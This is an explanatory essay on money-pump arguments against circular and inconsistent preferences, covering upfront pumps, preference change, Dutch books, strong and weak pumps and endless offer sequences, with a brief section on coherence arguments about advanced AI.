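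A candidate who expects to take B after refusing has a good reason to pay, so paying isn't irrational and the candidate still has a good choice. The proof doesn't apply to the pump with repeated offers, where accepting the first offer leads to further choices and the candidate may be unsure how they would make them.

Isaac Levi defended such agents by arguing that they never pass over a better option available at the time. At the first offer, the candidate can't choose to keep A without paying, because that depends on what they do later. *Money-Pump Arguments* accepts that paying is rational given the candidate's preferences. It criticizes the preferences themselves, because their circularity prevents the candidate from counting on keeping A.

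With the upfront design, the dean also needs only one trade, rather than thirty, to take $600. Suppose a step up the ranking is worth $30 to the candidate however much they have already paid. The dean announces thirty offers: A for $600, B for $580, C for $560, A for $540, and so on down to C for $20. Accepting any offer ends the dealing. The candidate prefers each offer to the next, so they reason backward from the last offer, accept the first, and pay $600.

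In Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's own version, the steps are one cent each and the candidate loses $1,000,000.02 in a single payment. The full series contains 100,000,002 possible offers, and refusing one every second would take more than three years. The candidate answers only one of them, and now foresees the long series instead of going through it.

The design also works on longer preference cycles. Someone with Rabinowicz's hundred options, who could lose money for years before noticing, would pay at the first of a hundred announced offers, and this would not depend on forgetting earlier trades.

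Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, had described a case similar to this pump. In terms of the contracts, the dean pays the candidate $20 for each swap to a less preferred contract, from A to B, from B to C and from C to A. Accepting all three would return the candidate to A with an extra $60. But a far-sighted candidate refuses the first swap, which ends the dealing, and gets nothing. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, remarks that giving up a sure gain might seem as bad as accepting a sure loss. But giving up the gain does not make anyone exploitable, because the dean gains nothing from the refusal.

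### A pump with at most two choices

Another possible defence is to avoid, where one can, any choice that might lead to a result one would never pick from the full list. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls this self-regulation. A self-regulating candidate refuses to pay $20 for A, since A for nothing is also on the list. Gustafsson replies that the proof above still shows that this refusal is irrational, and he also gives a pump that self-regulation can't stop.

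This version uses a lottery. Suppose the candidate holds a ticket that gives an equal chance of each contract. After the draw, the dean will offer to replace the contract drawn with one the candidate prefers to it, for $20. The candidate will accept the swap whichever contract they draw, taking C in place of A, A in place of B, or B in place of C. They still have an equal chance of ending up with each contract, but are certain to be $20 poorer. If the dean offers before the draw to cancel the later swap for $10, the candidate should pay.

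The candidate could have refused the swap and kept the ticket at no cost. Self-regulation can't help, because the candidate can expect to lose either $10 or $20, and would never pick either result from the full list. The candidate faces at most two choices and makes one.

### A pump without predictions

Dougherty's version doesn't require the agent to predict anything. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and owns a pint of each. A seller called Mr Whippee announces that he will give her strawberry for vanilla and a small fee, then chocolate for strawberry, and finally vanilla for chocolate.

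| Jones's later choices | If she accepts the first trade | If she refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts both | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate, minus the fee | 2 vanilla, 1 chocolate |
| Accepts only the second trade | 1 strawberry, 2 chocolate, minus the fee | 1 vanilla, 2 chocolate |
| Accepts only the third trade | 1 vanilla, 2 strawberry, minus the fee | 2 vanilla, 1 strawberry |
| Refuses both | 2 strawberry, 1 chocolate, minus the fee | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate |

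In every row, accepting the first trade gives Jones one more pint of strawberry, one less of vanilla, and a little less money. She prefers this, so she should accept the trade regardless of what she does later. The same holds for the other two trades. If she accepts all three, she ends up with the pints she started with and less money.

This pump avoids the doubt about trusting oneself after a mistake, but it covers fewer cases. It requires goods that come in units, and preferences that don't depend on how many units the agent already has. Nobody can hold three professorships at once, so it doesn't work on the dean's candidate. Dougherty also mentions someone whose preferences are circular for single pints but not for larger amounts, and admits that the argument does not apply to this person.

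Jones's choices also must not affect one another. If refusing the first trade would cause her to refuse the other two, she should compare refusing everything with accepting everything, and refuse. Dougherty thinks it is enough that her choices don't change her preferences and that she always chooses based on them. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz disagree, because one choice might make her less rational when she makes the next.

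### What remains of the critique

These pumps don't require endless offers, and the upfront pump doesn't require an agent who judges each offer alone. So the upfront pump can't be dismissed on the grounds that people die or that they can see where a series of trades is heading. The pumps still require the other two parts of the repetition assumption, but in weaker forms.

The candidate can refuse every offer, but only accepting one stops the dean from making the next. If they could leave with A before he began, and he couldn't follow, they would. A defender of the argument can reply, as with binding oneself, that the problem need not include this extra option. But the upfront pump is of little use as practical advice to someone who can leave.

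Preferences must still stay the same, but only for the length of the problem. The upfront pump requires only that the candidate expect them to stay the same, since the candidate chooses only once. Suppose they expect to lose interest in C by the third offer and therefore to keep A. Refusing the second offer would then lead to A, which they prefer to B, so they would refuse it. Refusing the first offer would therefore let them keep A without paying. They refuse all three offers and pay nothing. A single expected change in preference stops the pump, even though it concerns an offer the dean would otherwise never have made.

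Dougherty defends the assumption of stable preferences by arguing that the question is whether circular preferences are rational, so it is fair to consider agents who keep them. This is convincing when the agent hears three offers in an afternoon. The million-dollar version requires much more stability, because the candidate must expect to keep the same ranking through offers that would take three years to hear.

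The argument also requires the candidate to know the whole problem in advance, which people almost never do in real trades. It requires separability too, because without it a resolute candidate could plan to refuse all three offers and then do so.

*Money-Pump Arguments* assumes that if some preferences would force a person to be irrational in even one possible situation, it is irrational to have them in every situation, because being rational should not depend on luck. It does not claim that anyone is likely to meet such a dean, or that circular preferences do much harm in practice. A critic who says that real people never face these offers is right about the practical danger, but to answer the argument they would have to reject the assumption about luck or deny that paying reveals a fault in the preferences.

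### A price small enough to pay

All these pumps require the agent to pay something for an option they prefer. Gustafsson's claim that every strict preference has some margin rules out the reply that the agent prefers never to pay. *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump*, a forum post, objects that if $1 is too much, there may be nothing of low enough value to ask for instead.

A lottery in which the agent pays $1 with a tiny probability might solve this. *Money-Pump Arguments* suggests a similar fix for agents who care only about things that come in whole units, such as the smallest coin. The dean would then collect only sometimes, but would still risk nothing. The post replies that probabilities can't be arbitrarily small either, because there has to be a physical way to produce them. Nobody could toss enough coins to run a lottery with odds of one in Graham's number, which is far too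 large to write out.

Physical limits on lotteries matter little to an argument about possible situations, and Gustafsson says the required prices need only be possible. A better objection is that the agent may be unwilling to pay anything for a preferred option. A candidate who cares about money first and uses the ranking of contracts only to break ties would not risk a cent at any odds for a better contract. No pump that charges money could work on this candidate, who would still happily trade round the circle for free. According to the post, such an agent is almost indistinguishable from one who is indifferent between the options. Showing that this candidate is irrational would therefore take an argument that doesn't rely on the loss of money.

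Very small prices also weaken the practical warning that circular preferences lead to ruin. One reply to the post suggests that the candidate pay with a lottery ticket, owing $1 only if it wins, and another puts the odds at about one in a billion. At that price per circle, the dean needs 600 billion circles on average to collect $600, which would take about 19,000 years at one circle a second. A single payment is still enough for the argument that circular preferences are irrational, but ruin again depends on an enormous number of offers, whether the dean makes them or the candidate only foresees them.

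### Exploitation as a symptom

Many defenders of the argument think the lost money only illustrates an inconsistency that is already there. Dougherty suggests imagining Mr Whippee as a kindly man who wants people to have the ice cream they like and lets them name the fee. Jones would still end up with what she started with, but with less money.

In *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, Levy (2014) quotes the philosopher David Lewis on the similar case of Dutch books. Lewis granted that sneaky bookmakers are rare and easy to refuse. He thought the fault was that a person open to a Dutch book holds two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, which is irrational even if nobody ever takes advantage of it.

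If this is right, repetition increases the money lost but doesn't strengthen the case against circular preferences. A defender of that case then has to explain what is inconsistent about them. The candidate's three preferences concern three different pairs of contracts, and Schick argues that someone can value each trade but not the whole series without contradiction.

Rabinowicz doubts that exploitability always reveals a fault, because beliefs can be well founded and still exploitable. Suppose someone suspects that they will be brainwashed tonight into doubting a claim. They think there is a one-in-five chance that this will lower their confidence in the claim to a half, and that if it does, the claim will still have a three-in-four chance of being true. A bookmaker sells them two bets at odds they consider fair:

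- A $1 bet that pays $5 if the brainwashing works.
- A $15 bet that pays $20 if the claim is true, with a refund if the brainwashing fails.

If the brainwashing fails, they lose the first bet and are $1 down. If it works, they gain $4 on the first bet, but then sell the second back to the bookmaker for $10, which now seems fair to them, and lose $5 on it. They lose $1 either way, even though their original beliefs were reasonable. Refusing today's bets would not prevent tomorrow's offer, and the bookmaker can add a small reward to each bet to make it worth taking.

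Rabinowicz suggests that circular preferences might also be well founded, for example when options differ in many respects, but acknowledges that the bettor expects their judgement to get worse, while the candidate expects their preferences to stay the same. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave open whether exploitability proves irrationality.

*Money-Pump Arguments* takes the stronger position that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could keep for free, and it also gives the exploiter a real role. It considers a pump by the philosopher John Cantwell in which the agent first picks one of three pairs: A for a fee or B for free; B for a fee or C for free; or C for a fee or A for free. Whichever pair they pick, the agent then pays the fee, although another pair offered the same thing for free. The pump needs only two choices, but someone who started with A may end up with C, which they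 prefer to A even after paying the fee.

Gustafsson does not count this as exploitation. If merely ending up with less than one could have had were irrational, even people with perfectly rational preferences would count as irrational when faced with some infinite series of offers. It is therefore hard to treat the exploiter as an optional part of the argument, because his free gain distinguishes the pumps Gustafsson accepts from those that would also count rational preferences as irrational.

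### Stating the argument at a single moment

In a 2013 article, Gustafsson tried to do without the exploiter. As Levy describes it, the department head offers Mr. S. a single choice among all three jobs, and whichever he takes, he prefers another. This is close to the argument Davidson and colleagues began with, and it doesn't require preferences that last beyond the moment of choice.

Levy objects that this argument assumes a person's preferences between pairs of options determine what they prefer among three. The philosopher John Broome's example of Maurice shows why they might not. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, and staying at home to visiting Rome. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home when he could go mountaineering would seem cowardly. Offered all three, he can happily choose Rome, which seems cultured and not cowardly.

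Maurice's preferences may not be circular, since staying at home to avoid the mountains is different from staying at home instead of seeing Rome. Levy therefore also considers someone who sees no such difference, and whose preferences between pairs do form a circle. Even this person could treat a choice among three options as a new situation and be content with one of them. Gustafsson had answered a similar worry by saying that we need to know only that Mr. S. would choose something, which we can ensure by forcing him to choose. Levy replies that the forced choice is bad only if Mr. S.'s preferences between pairs still apply when there are three options.

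The upfront pump, which came seven years later, avoids this objection. Each of its choices is effectively between two results, so it relies only on preferences between pairs. But the candidate must at least expect those preferences to last for three offers. The single-moment version doesn't require preferences to last, but it requires preferences between pairs to settle a choice among three options.

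In *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, Piper (2014) agrees that the bribes only illustrate the inconsistency, but argues that a single choice can't reveal circular preferences. If Mr. S. chooses once, the job he takes is the one he most prefers. Circular preferences can appear only when he compares the jobs in pairs, one after another.

Piper's argument assumes that choices determine what a person prefers. If a preference is instead a disposition, as Davidson and colleagues held, Mr. S. can have all three preferences at the same moment, before he has chosen anything, and only the evidence for them takes time to collect.

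## Whether preferences stay the same, and what happens when they change

If a preference is a disposition, it can outlast any single choice, but being a disposition doesn't determine how long it lasts. An agent's preferences are stable over a period if the agent ranks the same options in the same order throughout. The more offers a money pump involves, the longer the agent's preferences must stay stable, and critics doubt that they would. People's preferences change, and repeatedly losing money seems like a good reason to change them.

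### Explaining behaviour without changing tastes

The most ambitious defence of stable preferences is *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, in which Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed treating tastes like the Rocky Mountains, as the same from year to year and for everyone. When behaviour changes, they argued, economists should keep looking for an explanation in prices, incomes or knowledge. They called unstable tastes "a convenient crutch" for economists whose analysis has got stuck.

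Their method separates what people buy from what they want. A household uses concert tickets, a free evening and its knowledge of music to produce what it values, which is the appreciation of music. Nobody sells appreciation, but it still has a price, which is the money, time and effort needed to produce one more unit.

The economist Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it becomes. Stigler and Becker reply that practice makes listening more productive without changing tastes. Suppose an hour is worth $20 to a listener and yields one unit of appreciation at first, but two after some years. Leaving aside the value of the practice itself, the price of a unit has fallen from $20 to $10, so the listener wants more units. A listener who used to want four units a week, and so listened for four hours, will now listen for five hours if they want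 ten units, but only three if they want six.

Heroin works the other way round, because each use makes euphoria harder to produce later. If a dose yields ten units of euphoria at first and five later, a user who cuts back from ten units to eight needs 1.6 doses instead of one, so drug use rises even though euphoria falls. Stigler and Becker infer that a tax on such a drug mostly takes money from addicts, whereas a tax on a habit like music would mostly reduce consumption.

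"De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" explains habit, advertising and fashion without assuming that tastes change. Comparing shops takes effort, so buyers have reason to keep returning to the same one. Advertising changes what buyers believe a product will do for them. People who follow fashion want social distinction, and they replace last year's coat because it no longer provides that.

Stigler and Becker admit that their hypothesis can't be proved directly, and they ask readers to judge it by its results. It is a useful rule for research, because a change in tastes can explain anything after the fact. But so can an unobserved skill or belief. The philosopher Richard Bradley replied that the beliefs we must assume to keep tastes fixed may be as arbitrary as the changes in taste they replace. Also, if preferences are brain states, heroin probably changes some of them, since it acts on the brain.

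Even if Stigler and Becker are right, their theory doesn't provide the constant preferences that a money pump requires. They hold fixed how people rank appreciation, euphoria and distinction, but let the ranking of tickets, doses and coats change with prices and skills. The dean's contracts are in the second group, so a candidate whose taste for prestige and comfort never changes may still rank the three contracts differently in the autumn than in the spring because the rent has gone up.

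### New information and new wants

Philosophers who study preference change distinguish derived preferences, which an agent holds because of another preference and a belief, from fundamental preferences, which do not depend on such a combination.

A student is deciding whether to apply to a university. She values a place at 20, a wasted application at −10 and not applying at 0, and thinks she has a 40% chance of getting in.

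| What changes | Expected utility of applying | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10 = 2 | Apply |
| She learns that her chance is only 30% | 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10 = −1 | Don't apply |
| She loses interest, and a place is now worth 10 | 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 | Don't apply |

Only the last row involves a change in what she fundamentally wants. Someone who sees only the unsent form can't tell the last two rows apart.

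Information can also cause a fundamental change. A sociable person who hears that someone they loved has died may lose all wish for company. The news has changed what they want, rather than taught them that parties are a poor way to get what they always wanted. So to classify a change, one has to ask whether the person's other preferences, combined with the new belief, give them a reason for the new ranking, not just whether they learned something first.

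It seems natural that some preferences are fundamental, meaning that a person simply likes one thing better than another. Some philosophers doubt this, since even a liking for chocolate depends on circumstances. But if every preference rested on another, the chain of reasons would have to go on forever, which a finite mind couldn't hold, or run in a circle, which is a strange way to justify anything.

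The difference between a change in choices and a change in preferences matters for the objection that people learn. Suppose the candidate refuses the dean's third offer. They may have realised that he intends to keep making offers, and so stopped trading, but they may still rank the contracts in a circle. Or the afternoon's trading may have made them lose interest in academic rank, and their ranking may no longer be circular. Announcing every offer in advance deals with the first case, but the second needs a different answer.

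### The two dates in a preference

"I prefer red shirts to green" doesn't specify a time. Davidson and colleagues filled this gap by attaching a date to each option. A preference then involves two dates, the day the person will wear the shirt and the day they rank the options.

The person who pays $1 to switch between green weekend shirts and red weekday ones prefers green for Saturday and red for Monday, whichever day you ask them. Someone whose tastes change might want red for Saturday when asked on Thursday, but want green when Saturday comes. If they start with a ticket for a green shirt, they may pay $1 on Thursday to swap it for a red one and another $1 on Saturday to swap it back.

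| Shirt wearer | Ranking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dated tastes | Green for Saturday and red for Monday, whenever asked | The colours they want, for $104 a year |
| Changing tastes | Red for Saturday when asked on Thursday, green for Saturday when asked on Saturday | The original ticket, $2 poorer |
| Cyclic tastes | For next Monday, yellow above red, green above yellow and red above green | The original ticket, $1 poorer |

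The wearers in the last two rows both pay to get back what they had, but only the one with cyclic tastes has a ranking that someone could fault at a single moment. *Money-Pump Arguments* grants that there seems to be nothing irrational about revising one's preferences. This is a good reason for Gustafsson to hold them constant in his decision problems. Without that condition, a loss like the one on Saturday could count against anyone whose tastes had ever changed. (The wearer with changing tastes can also protect themselves by foreseeing the change, since they would then see on Thursday that the red ticket leads back to the green one, minus $2.)

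Gustafsson also uses the constancy of preferences to answer the philosopher Brian Hedden, who compared a person at different times to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Hedden argues that since rational players can fail together, a series of rational choices by one person might fail too. Gustafsson replies that the dilemma arises only because the players want different things. The candidate's earlier and later selves have the same ranking, and each knows what the previous ones did, so they should be able to coordinate.

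That reply is fair for the candidate, but it doesn't apply to the wearer with changing tastes, who really does want one thing on Thursday and another on Saturday.

### Momentary states and whole histories

Attaching dates to outcomes leads to a larger dispute about what preferences rank. One answer is that they rank momentary states, such as holding contract A or being in Chicago. On this view, someone who prefers B to A is ready to move from A to B whenever they are in A. Constancy is then a strong assumption, because the agent must be just as ready to move next year as today. The view also makes some people look confused when they aren't making a mistake. For example, someone who enjoys travelling from Chicago to New York, on to San Francisco and back to Chicago will always pay for the next flight.

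The rival answer is that preferences rank whole histories of the world, past and future included. The traveller ranks a life of touring above a life in one place, and buys it. But the candidate can then give the same excuse, claiming to prefer a history in which they pay the dean $60 and finish with the contract they started with. The bare theory can't rule this out, because any series of choices is the best one according to some ranking of histories.

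Critics of this view add that nobody chooses between complete histories. People have preferences about particular events, and would have to work out an opinion about a whole life from those. The critics also point out that money-pump arguments are about successive choices by an agent whose preferences persist. Philosophers have taken these arguments seriously for decades, but the arguments would have been a misunderstanding from the start if the theory had never been about such choices.

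Defenders of histories reply that nobody has to compare them in every detail. A person who cares only about money and the colour of Monday's shirt is indifferent between all histories that agree on those two things, so a theorist can group the histories into a few outcomes. Each trade is then a chance to affect which outcome comes about. The tickets for next Monday's shirt work this way, and their holder can lose money. The argument also requires that the trades themselves make no difference to what the person wants, which rules out someone who enjoys haggling.

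Histories can also be used to test whether people who say they like going round in circles really have circular preferences. Suppose the traveller chooses now between three plans for next June: touring, staying in Chicago and staying in New York. A traveller who just likes touring will rank it first. If the traveller instead ranks the plans in a circle, a dealer can trade June tickets with them and charge for the last swap.

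It therefore seems better to state the argument as a ranking of histories, since this distinguishes the traveller from the ticket holder. But this works only if we limit which differences between histories can count.

### When two outcomes count as different

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson counts two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them. An agent can reasonably care whether they wear red on a Saturday or a Monday, so those outcomes are different. But Gustafsson thinks an agent can't reasonably care, for its own sake, whether Monday's red shirt comes from a ticket they kept or one they bought back, so those outcomes count as the same, apart from the money.

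John Broome had proposed a similar rule, under which two outcomes are different if and only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. The two rules disagree about options so unlike each other that rationality forbids ranking them, even as equals. If a life as a surgeon and a life as a poet were such options, Broome's rule would count them as one outcome, which is absurd, while Gustafsson's would count them as two.

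Gustafsson's rule has its own puzzle. Suppose the coffee drinker cares only about taste, and that rationality requires indifference between cups that taste the same to them. Then one lump of sugar is the same outcome as two, and two the same as three. But the drinker can taste the difference between one and three, so those must be different outcomes. Gustafsson answers that the drinker can tell one lump from two indirectly, by comparing each with three, because one lump tastes noticeably different from three and two lumps don't.

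The rule also makes Maurice potentially vulnerable to a money pump. He prefers the mountains to staying at home only because he doesn't want to be a coward. If "staying at home when Rome is the only alternative" were a separate outcome, nobody could offer him a choice between it and the mountains, so nobody could test a circular ranking that included it. Gustafsson thinks Maurice may care about being a coward but not about the list of alternatives as such. The outcome is therefore really "staying at home without being a coward", and someone could offer him a choice between that and the mountains. If he still prefers the mountains, his ranking is circular and a money pump can exploit it.

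To apply the rule, one must already know which indifferences rationality requires. This is easy in the case of shirts, but Gustafsson and his critics disagree about which indifferences it requires of a candidate who minds having been fooled.

### Changing one's mind to escape the pump

Critics of the money-pump argument mainly claim that an agent who keeps losing money would change their preferences. Paul Anand, Sven Ove Hansson and Robert Nozick all objected that the argument must allow for such revision. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* replies that if an agent has to drop a circular ranking to stop losing money, the argument against that ranking has succeeded. Hansson suspected that people revise their preferences because new options appear. Gustafsson answers that his agents know every offer in advance, so no option is new to them.

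A subtler proposal combines the revision with a plan. When the candidate decides to refuse every offer, they also revise their ranking so that A comes first, and the dean can no longer tempt them. Gustafsson calls this version of resolute choice the Revision Approach. He repeats that defending the candidate this way means conceding the fault. His reply about agents who bind themselves also applies here, because revising one's ranking is an extra option, and it may be worse for the candidate than paying the dean's fee.

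Gustafsson understands a preference as a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. On this account, a person can have circular preferences without having noticed. So even if the candidate had never compared the contracts before the dean laid them out, settling on a different ranking would revise existing preferences rather than form new ones.

It is less clear that having to change a preference always means something was wrong with it. Imagine a town that fines people $60 for preferring tea to coffee. The inhabitants can avoid the fine by losing that preference, but this doesn't show that anything is wrong with it. If the need to change were enough to discredit a preference, a suitable fine could discredit any preference. The candidate's case differs because the town charges people just for having the preference, whereas the candidate pays through their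 own choices and could have paid nothing by making a different series of choices.

Gustafsson's reply therefore depends on his principle that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could keep for free. Anyone who accepts the principle should accept the reply, but someone who agrees with Isaac Levi that circular preferences merely incur a kind of tax will think the candidate is more like the tea drinkers.

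The critic's factual claim can be true whatever it implies about the ranking people started with. If people who lose money soon change what they want, few of them will keep losing it for long.

### Three ways to repair a circle

Suppose the candidate does change. Reversing any one of the three preferences in their circle produces a consistent ranking. The table shows how the candidate would respond to the dean's original offers (C for A, then B for C, then A for B, at $20 each) under each new ranking, assuming that every step up the ranking is worth more to them than the fee.

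| Preference reversed | New ranking | Dealings with the dean |
|---|---|---|
| C above A | A, B, C | Refuses the first offer and keeps A |
| B above C | C, A, B | Pays $20 for C and stops |
| A above B | B, C, A | Pays $40 for B and stops |

None of the three pays for something they could have kept for free, so all three are safe from the money pump. But they want different careers, since each contract comes first in one ranking, second in another and last in the third. The loss gives the candidate a reason to give up circular preferences, but it doesn't explain or let us predict which ranking they will adopt instead.

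There are eight ways to settle three pairwise comparisons, and six of them are consistent rankings. Three of these are one reversal away from the candidate's circle and three are two reversals away. Reversing all three preferences gives the opposite circle, which the dean can exploit by making his offers in the opposite order. Weakening one preference to indifference isn't enough to make them consistent, because if the candidate ranks A above B and B above C, transitivity requires them to rank A above C rather than be indifferent between the two.

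Hansson's own work on preference change includes the principle that when an agent adopts a new preference, the rest of the ranking should change as little as possible. This favours one reversal over two, but doesn't determine which of the three single reversals to make. Hansson also allows an agent to treat some preferences as more open to change than others. That could determine which one to reverse, but only with information that the circle doesn't contain.

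The smallest change may not be the most sensible one either. The candidate thinks one step in rank is worth giving up $500 but two steps aren't worth $1,000. If they conclude that two steps must be worth twice as much as one, they will reverse only the preference for C over A. But they may decide that $500 had looked too small to worry about, and that only the $1,000 comparison showed how much they care about money. Then they will rank C first, B second and A last, which takes two reversals.

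Sometimes a person whose preferences form a cycle can tell which one is mistaken by comparing the options, without losing any money. Suppose someone can choose a prize of five lovely plates, the same five plus ten ugly ones, or five ordinary plates. They may prefer the mixed set to the lovely one because it contains more plates, the ordinary set to the mixed one because its average quality is higher, and the lovely set to the ordinary one because it is nicer. But the mixed set includes all the lovely plates, and the ugly ones can be thrown away. The mixed set is therefore at least as good as the lovely set, which is better than the ordinary one, so the preference for the ordinary set over the mixed set is the mistake.

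### Whether losing agents become more coherent

All this assumes that an agent will move towards consistency when its inconsistent preferences cause it trouble. Writers on artificial intelligence have disagreed about whether to expect this in their debates over coherence arguments. These are arguments, such as the money pump, that an agent without consistent preferences does worse by its own standards.

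The researcher Rohin Shah had argued against using coherence arguments to show that advanced AI will be goal-directed, which means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defended the connection. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* illustrates how inconsistent preferences waste effort with a company that goes through three chief executives who disagree about everything. One week it tries to expand into textiles, and the next it cuts everything outside its main business. Effort is wasted even if none of the three sabotages the others. The same page compares a creature that values red balls twelve times as much as blue ones with a creature that values them inconsistently. The two are very similar, except that the consistent one wastes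 a little less.

The company in the example would waste less if it kept any one of its chief executives, so the argument from waste does not establish which one it should keep.

A deeper objection is that the candidate has no more reason to dwell on the loss than on the gains. They are $60 poorer, but each of the three trades that led to the loss looked like an improvement. Those apparent improvements could just as well make them carry on as the loss could make them reform.

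The objection is stronger when the inconsistency involves money. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. They would swap $1 for an apple, the apple for $2, the $2 for two apples and the two apples for $4, and would be equally willing to make these trades in reverse. Their preferences imply that every sum of money is worth the same, so losing money gives them no reason to become more or less coherent.

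One answer is that people compare their current position with their position a few steps ago. The candidate sees that they have the same contract and $60 less, and none of their circular preferences ranks less money above more. Money also helps them get most of the other things they want, so most of their other preferences favour stopping. More generally, someone whose preferences conflict can often satisfy all of them better by reducing the conflict.

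This seems right about the candidate, whose inconsistency is confined to jobs. It is less convincing for the apple trader. That trader also prefers $2 to $1 when comparing them directly, but this is now one of several jointly inconsistent judgements, and the trader would need a reason to trust it over the others.

Repairing the preferences can also leave the candidate worse off by their old ranking. Suppose they reverse their preference for C over A, and an honest university then offers them a choice between just those two contracts. They will take A, which the old ranking places below C. If honest offers are common and crooked deans are rare, they have little reason, by the old ranking, to reform. Stigler and Becker make a related point about habits: making decisions takes effort, and a full calculation often isn't worth it.

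Random changes of mind wouldn't generally produce coherence, though they help a little when there are only three options. In that case, reversing one preference at random always breaks a circle, and it turns a consistent ranking into a circle only one time in three. But ten options make 45 pairs, and only about one in ten million ways of settling those pairs gives a consistent ranking. So if agents with many options become more coherent, something other than random change must be the cause.

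*Agency and Coherence* suggests that the pressure to be coherent comes from other agents. Without other agents, an incoherent creature falls into a trap only by chance, but coherent agents seek out incoherent ones and take their resources. This pressure doesn't require the victims to notice anything or change their minds, since they may lose out to others. The essay predicts that the pressure will be weaker on AI models, because developers mostly train them alone. However, neither this pressure nor the candidate's own losses favor any one of the three repaired rankings, because the dean can't get free money from any of them.

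Some evidence also counts against a general trend towards coherence. Marginal Revolution's *Are smarter entities more coherent?* (2023) presents a comparison of animals, people, organisations and machine-learning models in which the smarter ones tended to be less coherent. The comparison relies on surveyed experts' judgement and uses "coherent" in a wider sense, to mean pursuing one consistent goal. A person whose aims change every few years counts as incoherent in this sense, even if their ranking has never been circular. The finding is therefore compatible with the claim that people fix circular rankings once these start to cost them money. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that intelligence alone makes an agent's wants more stable.

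## Sequences of choices that never end

A candidate who never revises a circular ranking will keep losing money for as long as the dean can restart the cycle. He can do this only if the candidate holds the original contract again and has money left, and the dean still has a contract to offer. The dean never runs out of contracts, because he gets one back each time he hands one over, and after three trades he holds the same two as before. The candidate eventually runs out of savings, unless the fees shrink quickly enough.

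### Pumps that can restart at once

In *Money pumping*, Stuart Armstrong distinguishes strong and weak money pumps. A strong pump returns both parties to the possessions and lottery tickets they started with, before any of the lotteries has taken place. A weak pump leaves the victim with what they would have had if they had never traded, but some lotteries may have taken place. The operator of a strong pump can start again immediately, charging a penny a round until the victim runs out of money or changes preferences, but the operator of a weak pump has to wait until the victim is in the same situation again, which may never happen.

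The dean's pump is strong. Armstrong proves that, if an agent can compare all its options and its preferences don't depend on how the options are worded, strong pumps work on it if and only if its preferences violate transitivity. Weak pumps work on agents with transitive preferences if and only if those preferences violate independence, the axiom that a preference between two prizes should stay the same when each becomes part of an otherwise identical lottery.

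*Money-Pump Arguments* gives an example of such a violation. Someone prefers $1 million for sure to an even chance of $3 million, because they don't want to risk getting nothing. But they prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since they might get nothing either way. Suppose they hold a ticket with a two-in-three chance of $1 million. A dealer can then make two offers:

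1. Before the draw, he offers to change the prize to a coin toss for $3 million, for a penny. The ticket would then give a one-in-three chance of $3 million, so they accept.
2. If the ticket wins, they now hold a coin toss and would rather have $1 million for sure. He changes the prize back for another penny.

If the ticket loses, they are a penny poorer than they would otherwise have been. The dealer can't start again until they have another ticket. With one ticket a week, the dealer would make about 87 cents a year on average.

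Someone with foresight would refuse the first offer, knowing they would reverse it later. Gustafsson therefore starts with a ticket whose prize is the coin toss. Before the draw, its holder doesn't want to swap the toss for $1 million, but knows they will if the ticket wins. They therefore pay the dealer in advance not to offer the swap, though he still collects only once per ticket.

Armstrong adds that the same trades can look like a service. If uncertainty makes someone nervous, they may be glad to pay to get rid of it. He thinks most people feel they are buying a service at the time but feel money-pumped afterwards, especially if it happens repeatedly.

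### Endless offers to a consistent agent

If the offers never end, even an agent with consistent preferences can lose money. Suppose a candidate who simply prefers more money to less holds contract A. The dean offers to add $20, then another $20, and so on without end. The candidate can refuse any offer and leave with everything received so far. But a candidate who never refuses must give it all back and pay an extra $20. (If each offer takes half as long as the one before, the dean can make all of them within an hour.)

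At every offer, accepting one more and then leaving is $20 better than leaving now. A candidate who accepts every offer for this reason ends up $20 poorer. Critics conclude that the money-pump argument proves too much, since it would imply that preferring more money to less is irrational.

Gustafsson replies with a proof by contradiction. If rationality required the candidate to accept every offer, a candidate with foresight would predict at the first offer that they will accept all the later ones. Accepting would then lose them $20, while refusing would let them keep A for free. They should therefore refuse, which contradicts the assumption. He also argues that accepting every offer is not permissible, let alone required, if it is irrational to choose an option that could rationally lead to a worse result than every rational result of the alternative.

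The proof doesn't show where the candidate should stop. Stopping at the first opportunity isn't always right, because the dean could begin by offering to go away for $20 and charge $40 to anyone who accepts all the raises. Gustafsson suggests that the candidate should act only on reasons they would still find convincing later. A reason to stop after exactly 1,000 raises would fail this test, because after 1,000 raises, taking one more would be just as good an idea. The wish not to pay for something they can keep for free passes the test, so the candidate leaves with A and no raise.

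This suggestion, which Gustafsson calls only a sketch, is less convincing than the proof. Someone who picked the number 1,000 at random and stuck to it would be $20,000 richer. Gustafsson can accept this, since he doesn't count giving up a sure gain as exploitation.

### Satan's apple

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) describe several consistent agents who end up badly off after an endless series of choices. One is in Purgatory, where God offers him two days in Heaven for every day he first spends in Hell. Each time he comes out of Hell, he accepts the same deal again, so he never gets to Heaven. Another repeatedly receives ten numbered roubles and burns the lowest-numbered rouble he has. He gains nine roubles each round, but after infinitely many rounds he has burned every rouble he ever received.

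Both men judge each offer separately, but they should have considered which later offers they would accept. Arntzenius and colleagues then describe a case in which doing so doesn't help.

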